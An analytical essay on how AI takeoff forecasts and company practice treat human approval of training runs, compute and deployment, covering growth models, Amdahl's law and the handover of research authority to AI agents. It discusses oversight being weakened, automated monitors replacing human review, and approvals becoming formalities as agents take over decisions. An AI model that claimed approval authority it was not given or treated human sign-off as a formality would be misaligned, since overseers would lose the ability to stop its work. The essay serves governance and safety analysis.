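# Human approval steps in AI takeoff scenarios: removed, kept as a formality, or able to stop the work

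## What a human approval step is, and three ways a scenario can treat it

A human approval step is a point in the development of an AI system where work may not proceed until an authorised person or committee approves it. Companies that build AI have many such steps, and published scenarios of very fast AI progress differ on what happens to them once AI systems do most of the research. Some scenarios remove the human from the process, some keep a person who signs but never refuses, and some keep a person who can stop the work.

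For example, a team of AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) has a new design for a language model. The agents have tested it in miniature to remove bugs, then at small scale, and it beat the current design both times. The remaining step is a large training run, the long computation that produces a new model. The chips for it are busy with other work, and only the head of research may reassign them. The agents write up their results, file a request and wait for her answer before the design can go any further.

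The route from miniature to large is based on the description of research inside an AI company in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. Most of the company's computing power, or compute, goes into one big training run. The research teams share the rest, and each does about one small run a week, with miniature test runs in between. Successful ideas move up in scale until they enter the big run.

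### Where people say yes

Releasing compute is one of several approval steps between an idea and a model in use. The main ones are:

- Dividing compute between research, the training of the next model and the customers who pay for the current ones. A company can also give agents an allowance to spend as they see fit, and then the approval step begins where the allowance ends.
- Starting a large training run, or letting one continue. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite runs of three months or more, so a mistaken yes is expensive.
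- Deploying a model internally, which means using it inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders ever get it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected companies to put their most advanced systems to work this way first.
- Releasing a model to outsiders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.
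- Changing the document that sets out how a model should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude, and the fictional company in *AI 2027* has a Spec. An edit carries over into every model that the company later trains on the document.
- Reviewing code and results before other work builds on them. People have already given up most of this: Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, calculate from company figures that staff review less than 0.01% of what agents do internally. Automated monitors handle the rest.

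Some approval steps are go/no-go decisions, meaning their effects are costly or hard to reverse. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, include expensive training runs, scaling up experiments, and internal and external deployment. They also include weakening oversight of AI agents, which is easy to overlook. They point out that a catalogue of AI research tasks by the research group Epoch AI includes choosing the next experiment and committing large amounts of compute to a project, but not relaxing the monitoring of agents. Checking a few lines of code is usually an approval step but not a go/no-go decision, unless the code is part of the system that monitors the agents.

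Approval at one stage does not guarantee approval at the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A scenario in which "the company deploys the model" may therefore leave out several decisions.

### Ability and authority

The agents in the example may know better than the head of research whether the design deserves the chips, but they still cannot take them. A system may be able to decide well without being allowed to decide.

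In their account of how companies hand research over to AI, Pistillo and colleagues divide decision-making into direction-setting (choosing the research questions and experiments) and authorization (approving go/no-go decisions). An agent could choose all the questions and experiments while a person still gives every approval. They find that, as of November 2026, companies have handed over decision-making less than any other part of the work, and senior staff still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. They treat the handover as complete only when agents have both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions.

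The milestones in takeoff forecasts mostly concern ability. A "superhuman AI researcher", as Kokotajlo and Lifland define it, can do the job of the company's best human researcher 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. Forethought, a research organisation, uses the term ASARA for AI systems that can fully automate AI research and development. Neither definition specifies who has the authority to approve the use of compute. A company could have such a system and still require a human to approve its compute, which would slow the work somewhat. It could also give that authority to a much weaker system.

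A few writers define the transfer of authority itself. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* uses "deferring" for an arrangement in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone does not amount to a permanent loss of human control, since people may retain effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. But a head of research who no longer understands the requests on her desk has the authority to decide on them without the ability to judge them, so it is doubtful how effective her decision right is.

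### Removed, formal and binding approval

Approval is removed when the work can proceed without a human's agreement. It is a formality when the company still asks a human, who in practice always agrees. It is binding when the human can refuse and has the information to do so, and a refusal takes effect. One scenario can use all three, for example by removing approval for code review, keeping it as a formality for compute, and making it binding for external release.

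A scenario can remove the approval step openly, as Redwood Research does with deference, or a model can leave it out by having no variable for it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate four main inputs: the initial speed-up from deploying ASARA, the returns to software research, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns to putting more researchers on a problem in parallel. None of these represents a human decision to approve or reject the work. Leaving approval out is not the same as predicting that companies will abolish it. A modeller might use the same equations because they believe approvals are quick or always granted, or because they have not thought about approvals.

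Even writers who care about decisions to train and deploy AI can easily leave out human approval. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow an acceleration: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time, such as a training run. Human approval would fit under either of the last two, but they mention it only in their policy advice. There they describe an intelligence explosion as a very rapid series of decisions to train and deploy, and ask whether public policy should govern those decisions. They also want companies to report how they decide to broaden the internal use of research systems.

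Formal approval is harder to detect, since the paperwork looks the same as for binding approval. Eli Lifland, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, gave an example in the AXRP podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By 2030 in the darker of the scenario's two endings, he said, humans might be "technically supposed to approve things" but have little real power, because the AI systems are so capable and each country fears falling behind the other. Pistillo and colleagues trace the general problem to work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole on formal and real authority in organisations: when subordinates prepare the options and the recommendation, the person in charge tends to ratify them.

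An approval step is binding only if it meets four conditions, and if any of them is missing, it is a formality at best. In the compute case, the head of research first needs usable evidence about the design and its risks, and a summary by the agents who want the chips is weak evidence by itself. She also needs time to assess the evidence, which she will not have if forty such requests arrive in one morning. Third, she needs the power to refuse without someone quietly reversing her decision later. Finally, her refusal has to take effect, so that the run does not start and the agents do not get the chips elsewhere.

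If a company's approvers have accepted every proposal, their approval may be a formality, or the proposals may all have been good. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing this directly by slipping deliberately flawed proposals in among the real ones and counting how many the approvers override. They also suggest that companies disclose every time an agent made a decision reserved for people, which is relevant to the fourth condition.

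The same test applies to real procedures. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. The ideal is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Chinese journalist 卜 describes the review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each have a veto. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

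On paper, that approval step does well on evidence, the power to refuse and effect. It is less certain that reviewers would have enough time, because the guidelines mention a deadline for answering alerts but no minimum period for studying a safety case. OpenAI was also still putting the guidelines into practice. There is some evidence that OpenAI can hold a run back. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. But the company chose to do this itself, which leaves open whether one reviewer could have forced the same result on colleagues who wanted to go ahead.

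### The software intelligence explosion and the cost of waiting

The scenarios that put the most pressure on approval steps share the idea of an "intelligence explosion". According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set one off. Chan and colleagues use the term for an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. A software intelligence explosion is one in which AI improves AI software without additional hardware.

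It works as a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, because a company can run many fast copies of them, and the larger workforce then produces better systems. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because an improved system can go back into the research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The improved system can go back that quickly only if somebody has already agreed to it. A turn of the loop that needs a new training run goes through at least two of the approval steps above, one to start the run and one to deploy the result internally. CSET notes that observers disagree about whether the loop has begun. Some see its early stages in the way AI researchers already use AI, while others see fairly ordinary tools in work that people still direct.

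Forecasters measure the acceleration with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI than with human researchers alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare two versions of the leading project. Neither can add much compute, and only one can use AI systems from after 2024 to speed up its research. If that one achieves in a week what the other achieves in N weeks, the multiplier is N. Their estimates are 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for an AI researcher vastly better than any human, and 2,000 for an AI that far exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task. At 250, one week of progress equals nearly five years of unaided work. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement, and the higher values are far above anything anyone has measured.

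What a human signature does to such a pace follows from Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for machines with many processors:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original time that stays at human pace, and s is the speed-up of the rest. If the original duration is 1, the human part still takes h, and the rest shrinks from 1 − h to (1 − h)/s. The overall speed-up is the old duration divided by the new one, or 1/(h + (1 − h)/s). As s grows without limit, (1 − h)/s approaches zero and the overall speed-up approaches 1/h. So if a twentieth of the original time stays at human pace, the whole can never go more than 20 times faster.

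The progress multiplier corresponds to the left-hand side of that equation, which already accounts for the slow parts. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would speed up the writing of code about 100 times, but its multiplier is only 5 because the researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and choose the next experiment. Time spent waiting for human approval would lower the multiplier in the same way. The law assumes that the steps follow one another, so if the agents can work on another project while they wait, the delay slows progress less than the formula implies.

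### Stories and growth models

A narrative scenario describes one possible course of events in detail, with dates and actors who make choices. A growth model is a set of equations that turns the modeller's estimates into a range of speeds or dates for progress. *AI 2027* includes both, and they give different dates for superintelligence. In the story, it arrives in December 2027. In the accompanying forecast, which is conditional on a superhuman coder in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the median at April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

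Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast informed the spacing of the milestones, but that the writers used it mainly to explain their reasoning, and that rewriting the story around a different speed would have taken a lot of work. He also said the writers tried to get the large points right and then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they gave the specific goals that the AI systems acquire in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

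Growth models and stories can mishandle approval steps in different ways. A growth model can leave out the approver without anyone noticing. A story about a contested training run has to include an approver, and its writers must decide whether that person can refuse. *AI 2027* does this with its joint company and government committee. But the committee's vote is a single imagined case, so it is evidence of what the writers found plausible and only weak evidence of how often real committees would vote that way.

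In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates. They also observe that decision-makers have underused forecasts, partly because forecasts seldom show how a decision would change the outcome. An approval step is such a decision, so a forecast that included one could show what would follow approval or refusal.

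*AI 2040*, a later work by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is a recommendation. It includes binding approval because the group wants governments and companies to adopt it, which is not evidence that they will.

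## Growth models that contain no human approval

The main growth models of AI research leave out human approval. Davidson and Houlden exclude it with an explicit assumption, while Kokotajlo and Lifland do not discuss it. The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts hold only if nobody deliberately slows the work. In these models, the limits on speed are mostly the supply of compute and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

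### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what happens once AI systems can do all AI research while the supply of chips stays fixed. Progress speeds up as AI improves AI, but the easy discoveries also run out, which slows it down. Forethought examines two major obstacles, the limited compute for experiments and the months it can take to train each new generation, and finds plausible ways around both. It addresses human choices in its caveats. The analysis describes what happens "by default", which assumes that companies follow their short-term interests and no social factors slow the pace, and Forethought adds that powerful stakeholders might coordinate to prevent that outcome.

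Davidson and Houlden then built a simulation to estimate how large and fast such an explosion would be. They needed a more exact definition of ASARA than "full automation", because a company could automate its research with slightly better replacements for its staff or with a million far better ones. In their definition, 30 AI systems of the same ability replace each researcher, and each system thinks at 30 times human speed. This multiplies the thinking that goes into research by 900.

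In Davidson and Houlden's simple economic model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8 times and having them think 30 times faster speeds it up 5.5 times, for a combined speedup of about 15 times. The combined speedup is less than 900 times because the compute for experiments stays the same and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Surveys of AI researchers implied values between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, which is deliberately low because weaker AI systems will already have made the easier improvements. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so at the median a doubling takes about 11 days.

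### When growth speeds up

Whether progress accelerates after that first jump depends on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software counts as doubling when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

Let S be the level of software and Q all the research done so far. By the definition of r, S grows in proportion to Q^r, so Q grows in proportion to S^(1/r). Once AI systems do the research, the effort they put in each day is proportional to S, which means that Q increases at a rate proportional to S. Differentiating S^(1/r) with respect to time gives (1/r) × S^(1/r) × (growth rate of S). Setting that proportional to S and rearranging:

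growth rate of S ∝ S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and each improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is 1, the software's percentage growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls. For example, making the software four times better doubles its growth rate when r = 2, while making it twice as good halves its growth rate when r = 0.5.

The simulation includes another parameter, p, for the diminishing returns to parallel labour. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2^p, or about 1.23 at the median p of 0.3, and the exponent becomes p(1 − 1/r). The formula above assumes p = 1. A smaller p makes any acceleration or slowdown more gradual, but the threshold between them stays at r = 1. At the median values the exponent is 0.05, so each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before. With p still at 0.3, each doubling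 takes about 14% less time at the top of the range for r and about 37% more at the bottom.

Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They start from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4, which is based on image-recognition software. They raise it to about 4 because better training also produces more capable models, and because techniques applied after the main training run add further gains. They then lower it to account for the lack of growth in compute and for the easy gains that researchers will have used up before ASARA arrives. Several of these steps are guesses, and the result is close to the threshold, so a modest error in one of them could change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

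Software also cannot improve forever, so the simulation lowers r by a fixed amount with each doubling until r reaches zero at a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden put this ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above ASARA in training efficiency. From the median starting value, r drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and progress slows from there.

They sample many values from these ranges and find about a 60% chance that the explosion packs more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it packs in more than ten. A year of progress here means total progress at recent rates, from chips and software together. Since they credit software with half of that, three years of progress in one requires six years' worth of software improvement. They compare three years of progress to the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. They call the model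 a back-of-the-envelope calculation and trust its results to one significant figure at most.

### Where a decision could have entered

Davidson and Houlden's scenario assumes "no further human bottlenecks on the pace of progress", which they explain excludes pauses to help people understand developments, make sure the AI is safe, or assess legal risk. The 60% is therefore the chance of a large explosion if there are no such pauses.

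The assumption removes several approval steps. The simulation begins after the company has deployed ASARA internally, so someone has already made that go/no-go decision. Every later improvement goes straight back into research, because the equations make research labour proportional to the level of software at each moment. Compute for experiments is constant, so no one has to divide it between competing projects, and Davidson and Houlden do not discuss who would.

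A variant of the model comes closer to including an approval step because it counts the time it takes to train new systems from scratch. Training runs would hold back research as it speeds up, so Davidson and Houlden assume that the company uses some of its software gains to shorten them, halving the training time each time the pace of progress doubles. Including training time in this way barely changes the results. But while better algorithms can shorten a training run, they do much less to shorten the week a committee might need to read a safety case.

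### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland rely less on economics and more on judgement about particular milestones. For each pair of successive milestones, they first estimate a "human-only, software-only" time, which is how long the company's human researchers would need to get from one to the next without help from the new AI systems, using a fixed stock of chips and no larger training runs. Then they estimate the progress multiplier at both milestones and simulate the progress between them, with the multiplier rising along the way.

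| From | To | Human-only time | Multiplier, start to end | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

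In the middle row, for example, nineteen years of work would take about nine months at 25 times the normal speed and four weeks at 250 times. The multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during the crossing, and the simulated median is between three and four months. Across the whole table, more than a century of human research takes less than a year.

The 19 years come from a short extrapolation. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that it takes about ten years' worth of research to build an AI that matches the company's median researcher, and five more to match the best, so total research grows by a factor of 1.5. They define the next gap as twice as wide, so total research has to grow by 1.5 squared, or 2.25, which brings it to about 34 years. Subtracting the first 15 leaves 19. The 80% interval for this estimate runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and the interval for the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million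 years.

The multiplier of 25 rests mainly on surveys. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine every researcher working 30 times faster, which leaves each of them a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. Extrapolating from informal polls about losing compute, they estimate this cuts the gain from 30 to about 7. They then adjust for having 30 times as many researchers, for all of them being as good as the best one, and for the blind spots that copies share, and get 26. A separate estimate, based on a survey of five current or former employees of AI companies, gives 24. Adding up sources of speed-up gave 417, which they set aside as too high.

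Kokotajlo and Lifland are more optimistic about the feedback loop than Davidson and Houlden, with estimates that imply an r of about 4 rather than 1.2. They think new algorithms unlock abilities that the old ones could not have reached with any realistic amount of compute, much as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without catching up with the best chess programs. Davidson and Houlden double their estimate to allow for gains in capability, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider too little. Davidson and Houlden calculate roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the *AI 2027* median.

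Kokotajlo and Lifland do not mention sign-offs, or leaders who might refuse a run. They list two dynamics they had no time to model, uncertainty about the multipliers and growth in compute, though they say the list is incomplete. They discuss how a company divides its compute, but as a source of speed. If the most important team normally gets 20% of the chips, giving it all of them would make it only about 1.5 times faster today, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With a superhuman coder, the team could launch one experiment right after another and go about five times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland count this "flexible prioritization" as a speed-up of 1.5 to 3 times.

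Taking the chips away from every other team is the kind of decision the head of research has to make in the example of the new model design. In the forecast, the company does this whenever it is useful, and the forecast includes no estimate of how long the company would argue about it. Human scientists manage the agents and set the research direction until the second milestone. After that, AI does all the research labour, including choosing the experiments.

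The human-only times may also implicitly include time spent on approvals. Nineteen years of research at a real company would include much waiting for budget decisions and permission to start large runs. The forecast divides the whole period, including any such waiting, by the multiplier. That would be reasonable if the multiplier already allowed for slow approvals, but the surveys behind it were about compute, speed and talent. The five employees in one survey were asked to imagine 30 fast AI copies of "each person at your company". Taken literally, that includes the executives, but the question left unclear whether a copy of an executive could approve anything.

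### The AI Futures Model

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, which covers both the period before full coding automation and the takeoff after it. The first of its three stages ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, and the third continues to superintelligence. The definition of an Automated Coder uses the company's hypothetical choice to measure how much the AI's labour is worth, and leaves open whether the company would let the AI approve anything.

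The new model's forecast for full coding automation is about three to five years later than the old one's. The largest correction was to how much AI helps before it can fully automate coding, which the old model overestimated. The old model also did not properly account for software improvements getting harder to find. The new one adds compute for experiments as an input and allows the company's chip supply to grow.

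For the takeoff, the AI Futures Project shifted its focus to research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. The counterpart to r > 1 is now a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. This happens if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, as it did in 38% of simulations with Lifland's original settings. In the median case, if only taste improved, each doubling would take 20% longer than the previous one, whereas in the *AI 2027* model each doubling took about 30% less time.

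The forecast dates have since moved a great deal. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Some of this instability comes from the model's structure. The model originally relied on time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. METR, which measures these horizons, objected in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that a single parameter, for whether the horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to anchor the model to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and also considered company revenue. Their forecasts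 became slightly earlier.

Forecasts became much earlier in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Even in the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model, made less than three months before, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. As recently as February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the story's pace, a figure they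 later raised to about 75%.

The forecast for 2027 applies only "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it does not cover futures in which a leader refuses a training run. Lifland and colleagues clearly regard refusal as possible, since they call for an industry-wide pause in the same post, but they give no probability that the condition will hold. A reader who wants the overall chance of such an AI in 2027 has to estimate that probability.

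In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli disputes the new dates on other grounds. He points out that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, and that getting from there to superiority in every field may depend on outside factors such as data. He also thinks that extra compute for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the data that forecasters use to measure the effect of AI may already reflect a decision about how to divide compute.

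### The case for leaving approval out

There are good reasons to leave human approval out of a model. Forethought wanted to know whether a software intelligence explosion is technically possible, and a company's internal rules would distract from that question. If progress would fizzle out even without human approval steps, those steps matter much less. If it would continue, its pace without them shows how much there is to control. Forethought hoped that describing the default course would help people change it. It recommends watching for early signs of an explosion and putting safeguards in place before AI research is fully automated.

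Compute is also a harder limit to remove than human approval, because a company can abolish an approval step in an afternoon but needs far longer to build a data centre. Modellers have measurements of how quickly algorithms improve and how many researchers that takes, but they would have little data on how often executives refuse a training run. The technical disputes are also about compute and data. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, for example, doubt that a software explosion would get beyond about a tenfold gain in efficiency, partly because research depends on experiments and data as well as on thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can generate much of the data itself and choose far more informative experiments.

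This defence works better for Forethought than for the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast. Davidson and Houlden state their assumption about human bottlenecks, so readers can discount the result accordingly. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast calendar dates, assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027 and no growth in training compute. A date for superintelligence depends on what companies do as well as on what is technically possible, but their forecast lacks the condition about a deliberate slowdown that the AI Futures Project attached to its later forecast in November.

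### Newman's objection

Steve Newman argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that the AI 2027 forecast needs nearly everything in AI research to speed up at once. That research involves much more than designing and running experiments. It also includes collecting data, managing training runs and evaluating safety, and Newman expects some of these other tasks to be hard to automate. He writes that Amdahl's law often starts to limit progress at speed-ups as small as 2, so a forecast of 2,000 is "pricing to perfection".

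Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated a simpler version of this. In their example, an AI is brilliant at choosing experiments but cannot help carry them out, which takes half of the researchers' time. If the experiments it chooses are ten times more valuable, progress can go ten times faster with the laboratory working at its old speed, even though Amdahl's law seems to cap the gain at a factor of two. Newman accepted that this can happen when progress is the product of two factors, but doubted that it carries over to a process with many different parts, where good choices in one place cannot make up for every slow step elsewhere.

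In the comments, he gave an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI gives little help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster, however good AI is at the other 190.

The most important reply came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who read each milestone as a statement about the AI's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman AI researcher has to do the whole job of the best human researcher, including the parts that would otherwise hold the work up, so by definition there are no ten activities at which it is useless. Even if it were only as good as a person at those ten, and extra copies did not help, it would still do them 30 times faster, which would raise Newman's ceiling from 100 to 3,000. If the AI is useless at something essential, it has not yet reached the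 milestone, and the disagreement is about how long that will take.

Newman agreed with that as a narrow technical point, and said his argument about Amdahl's law had rested mostly on misunderstanding the milestones. He still thought that "AI researcher" was a misleading name for a system with such broad abilities, and that the forecast probably underestimated the time needed to build one. Greenblatt thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long, and on balance expected a slower takeoff than Kokotajlo and Lifland did.

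### Skill and authority

Greenblatt's reply holds for skills because the definition guarantees them, but the definition does not guarantee authority. In the earlier example, the agents have to wait for the head of research however well they can judge the design, and so would the best human researcher at the company. An AI that can do that researcher's job 30 times faster therefore reaches the approval step sooner but still has to wait for approval.

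The discussion under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* shows how the question came to exclude the authority to approve work. Lifland said the milestones should cover everything that researchers and engineers inside AI companies do to make AI better at AI research. He was mostly against adding activities that other people do, and the main one he could think of was data collection. His definition would presumably exclude an executive who releases compute or a board committee that reviews a deployment. Another commenter divided the work of building better models into six parts, then suggested setting aside safety research and evaluation, as well as the part that included legal compliance, to estimate how quickly a company could improve its models internally.

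Two remarks in the thread came close to identifying the missing human approval step. Newman imagined a delay between the creation of superhuman models and their adoption by the whole organisation, although he conceded that it might not matter inside a leading AI company. Someone with an interest in data centres pointed out that a company must reserve thousands of chips and secure a budget for a large training run, and doubted that this counts as day-to-day work an AI could simply take over. Neither remark changed the definitions.

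Part of Kokotajlo and Lifland's answer does apply to approvals. If AI systems choose experiments that are ten times more valuable, each approval from the head of research yields ten times as much progress. The agents could also present their evidence more clearly, so that she decides sooner. But this only helps when she agrees. If she turns down the training run, its extra value is lost, and the skills that define a superhuman AI researcher don't change her answer.

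The company could remove the delay by letting the AI approve the run itself, but it doesn't have to. The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 therefore hold only if the company gives up most of its human approvals or the remaining approvers say yes very quickly. The milestones include neither condition.

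## The prediction that companies will hand approval to AI

Pistillo and colleagues predict that companies will choose to give up human approval because keeping it will slow them down more and more. In this process, which they call "Handoff", AI agents first take over the execution of research, such as writing code and preparing training data, then the review of that work, and finally the decisions. Unlike the growth models, which include no human approver, this is a forecast of how managers will behave, and the companies have published some relevant figures.

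### Why human steps become more expensive to keep

The argument starts from Amdahl's law. Once agents do most of the work, the steps people still do limit the overall speed, and automating one more of them helps more than automating the previous one did. If the automated work takes almost no time, cutting the human share of the original time from 50% to 40% raises the overall speed-up from 2 to 2.5, while cutting it from 20% to 10% raises the speed-up from 5 to 10. Removing an approval step can therefore bring a larger speed-up as other steps are automated, even if the approval takes no longer than before.

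There are signs of this at Anthropic. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) describe human attention as the bottleneck on what the company's agents produce. By August, agents worked six hours interactively with staff for every hour the employees themselves worked. Wilmers and colleagues also found that Claude sessions spend about 80% of the time waiting for human input, a figure that Pistillo and colleagues quote. This figure overstates the delay caused by approval, because a waiting session may need its next task or a missing detail rather than permission.

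Anthropic has already automated part of its human code review. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review became a bottleneck. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. A retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website for Claude.

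Competition is also expected to push companies to hand approval to AI, because a company that drops a human step moves faster than a rival that keeps it. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's expectation that an early advantage could compound into a "durable lead" once models help build their successors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that having AI improve AI is the core business plan. He also reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

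Whether such a lead would last depends on how fast progress accelerates, which the growth models try to estimate. If two companies follow the same path a month apart, the leader's advantage widens while progress accelerates and narrows when it slows. At Davidson and Houlden's median values, progress accelerates only slightly, so a month's head start would grow slowly. But executives who fear that a rival will gain a permanent lead may drop human approval anyway.

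### How far the handover had gone

By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. In September, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) had reported the company's figure as about three. Automated monitors do nearly all the reviewing.

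On decisions, Pistillo and colleagues report, citing Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

"Leads" is level 4 on the 0-to-5 scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides an AI company's work into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each one. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. It works with little or no human involvement only at level 5. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective.

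The jump to 26% therefore means that people direct much of the work less closely. By definition, a human still approves any task on which Claude leads. Anthropic found that no measured part of its research had reached level 5, although more than 90% was at level 3 or above.

Pistillo and colleagues are inconsistent. In their summary, they take the 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI. Later they report that consequential go/no-go decisions remain with people such as chief executives, chief scientists, responsible scaling officers (who oversee a company's safety policy) and safety committees. The scale supports the later statement. Their warning that an average can hide a closed loop is sounder, because AI might lead every task in one line of research while people stay involved in the others.

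### Choosing the research

Pistillo and colleagues distinguish direction-setting (choosing the research) from authorization (approving go/no-go decisions). Agents have made more visible progress in direction-setting.

In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment.

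Anthropic calls direction-setting, by which it means choosing the problem, the only meaningful human role in that project. Pistillo and colleagues define direction-setting to include choosing experiments, and by that definition the agents had already taken over a large part of it.

A test of research judgement gave more mixed results. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. These results give researchers good reason to ask for a model's opinion, but much less reason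 to let it decide alone.

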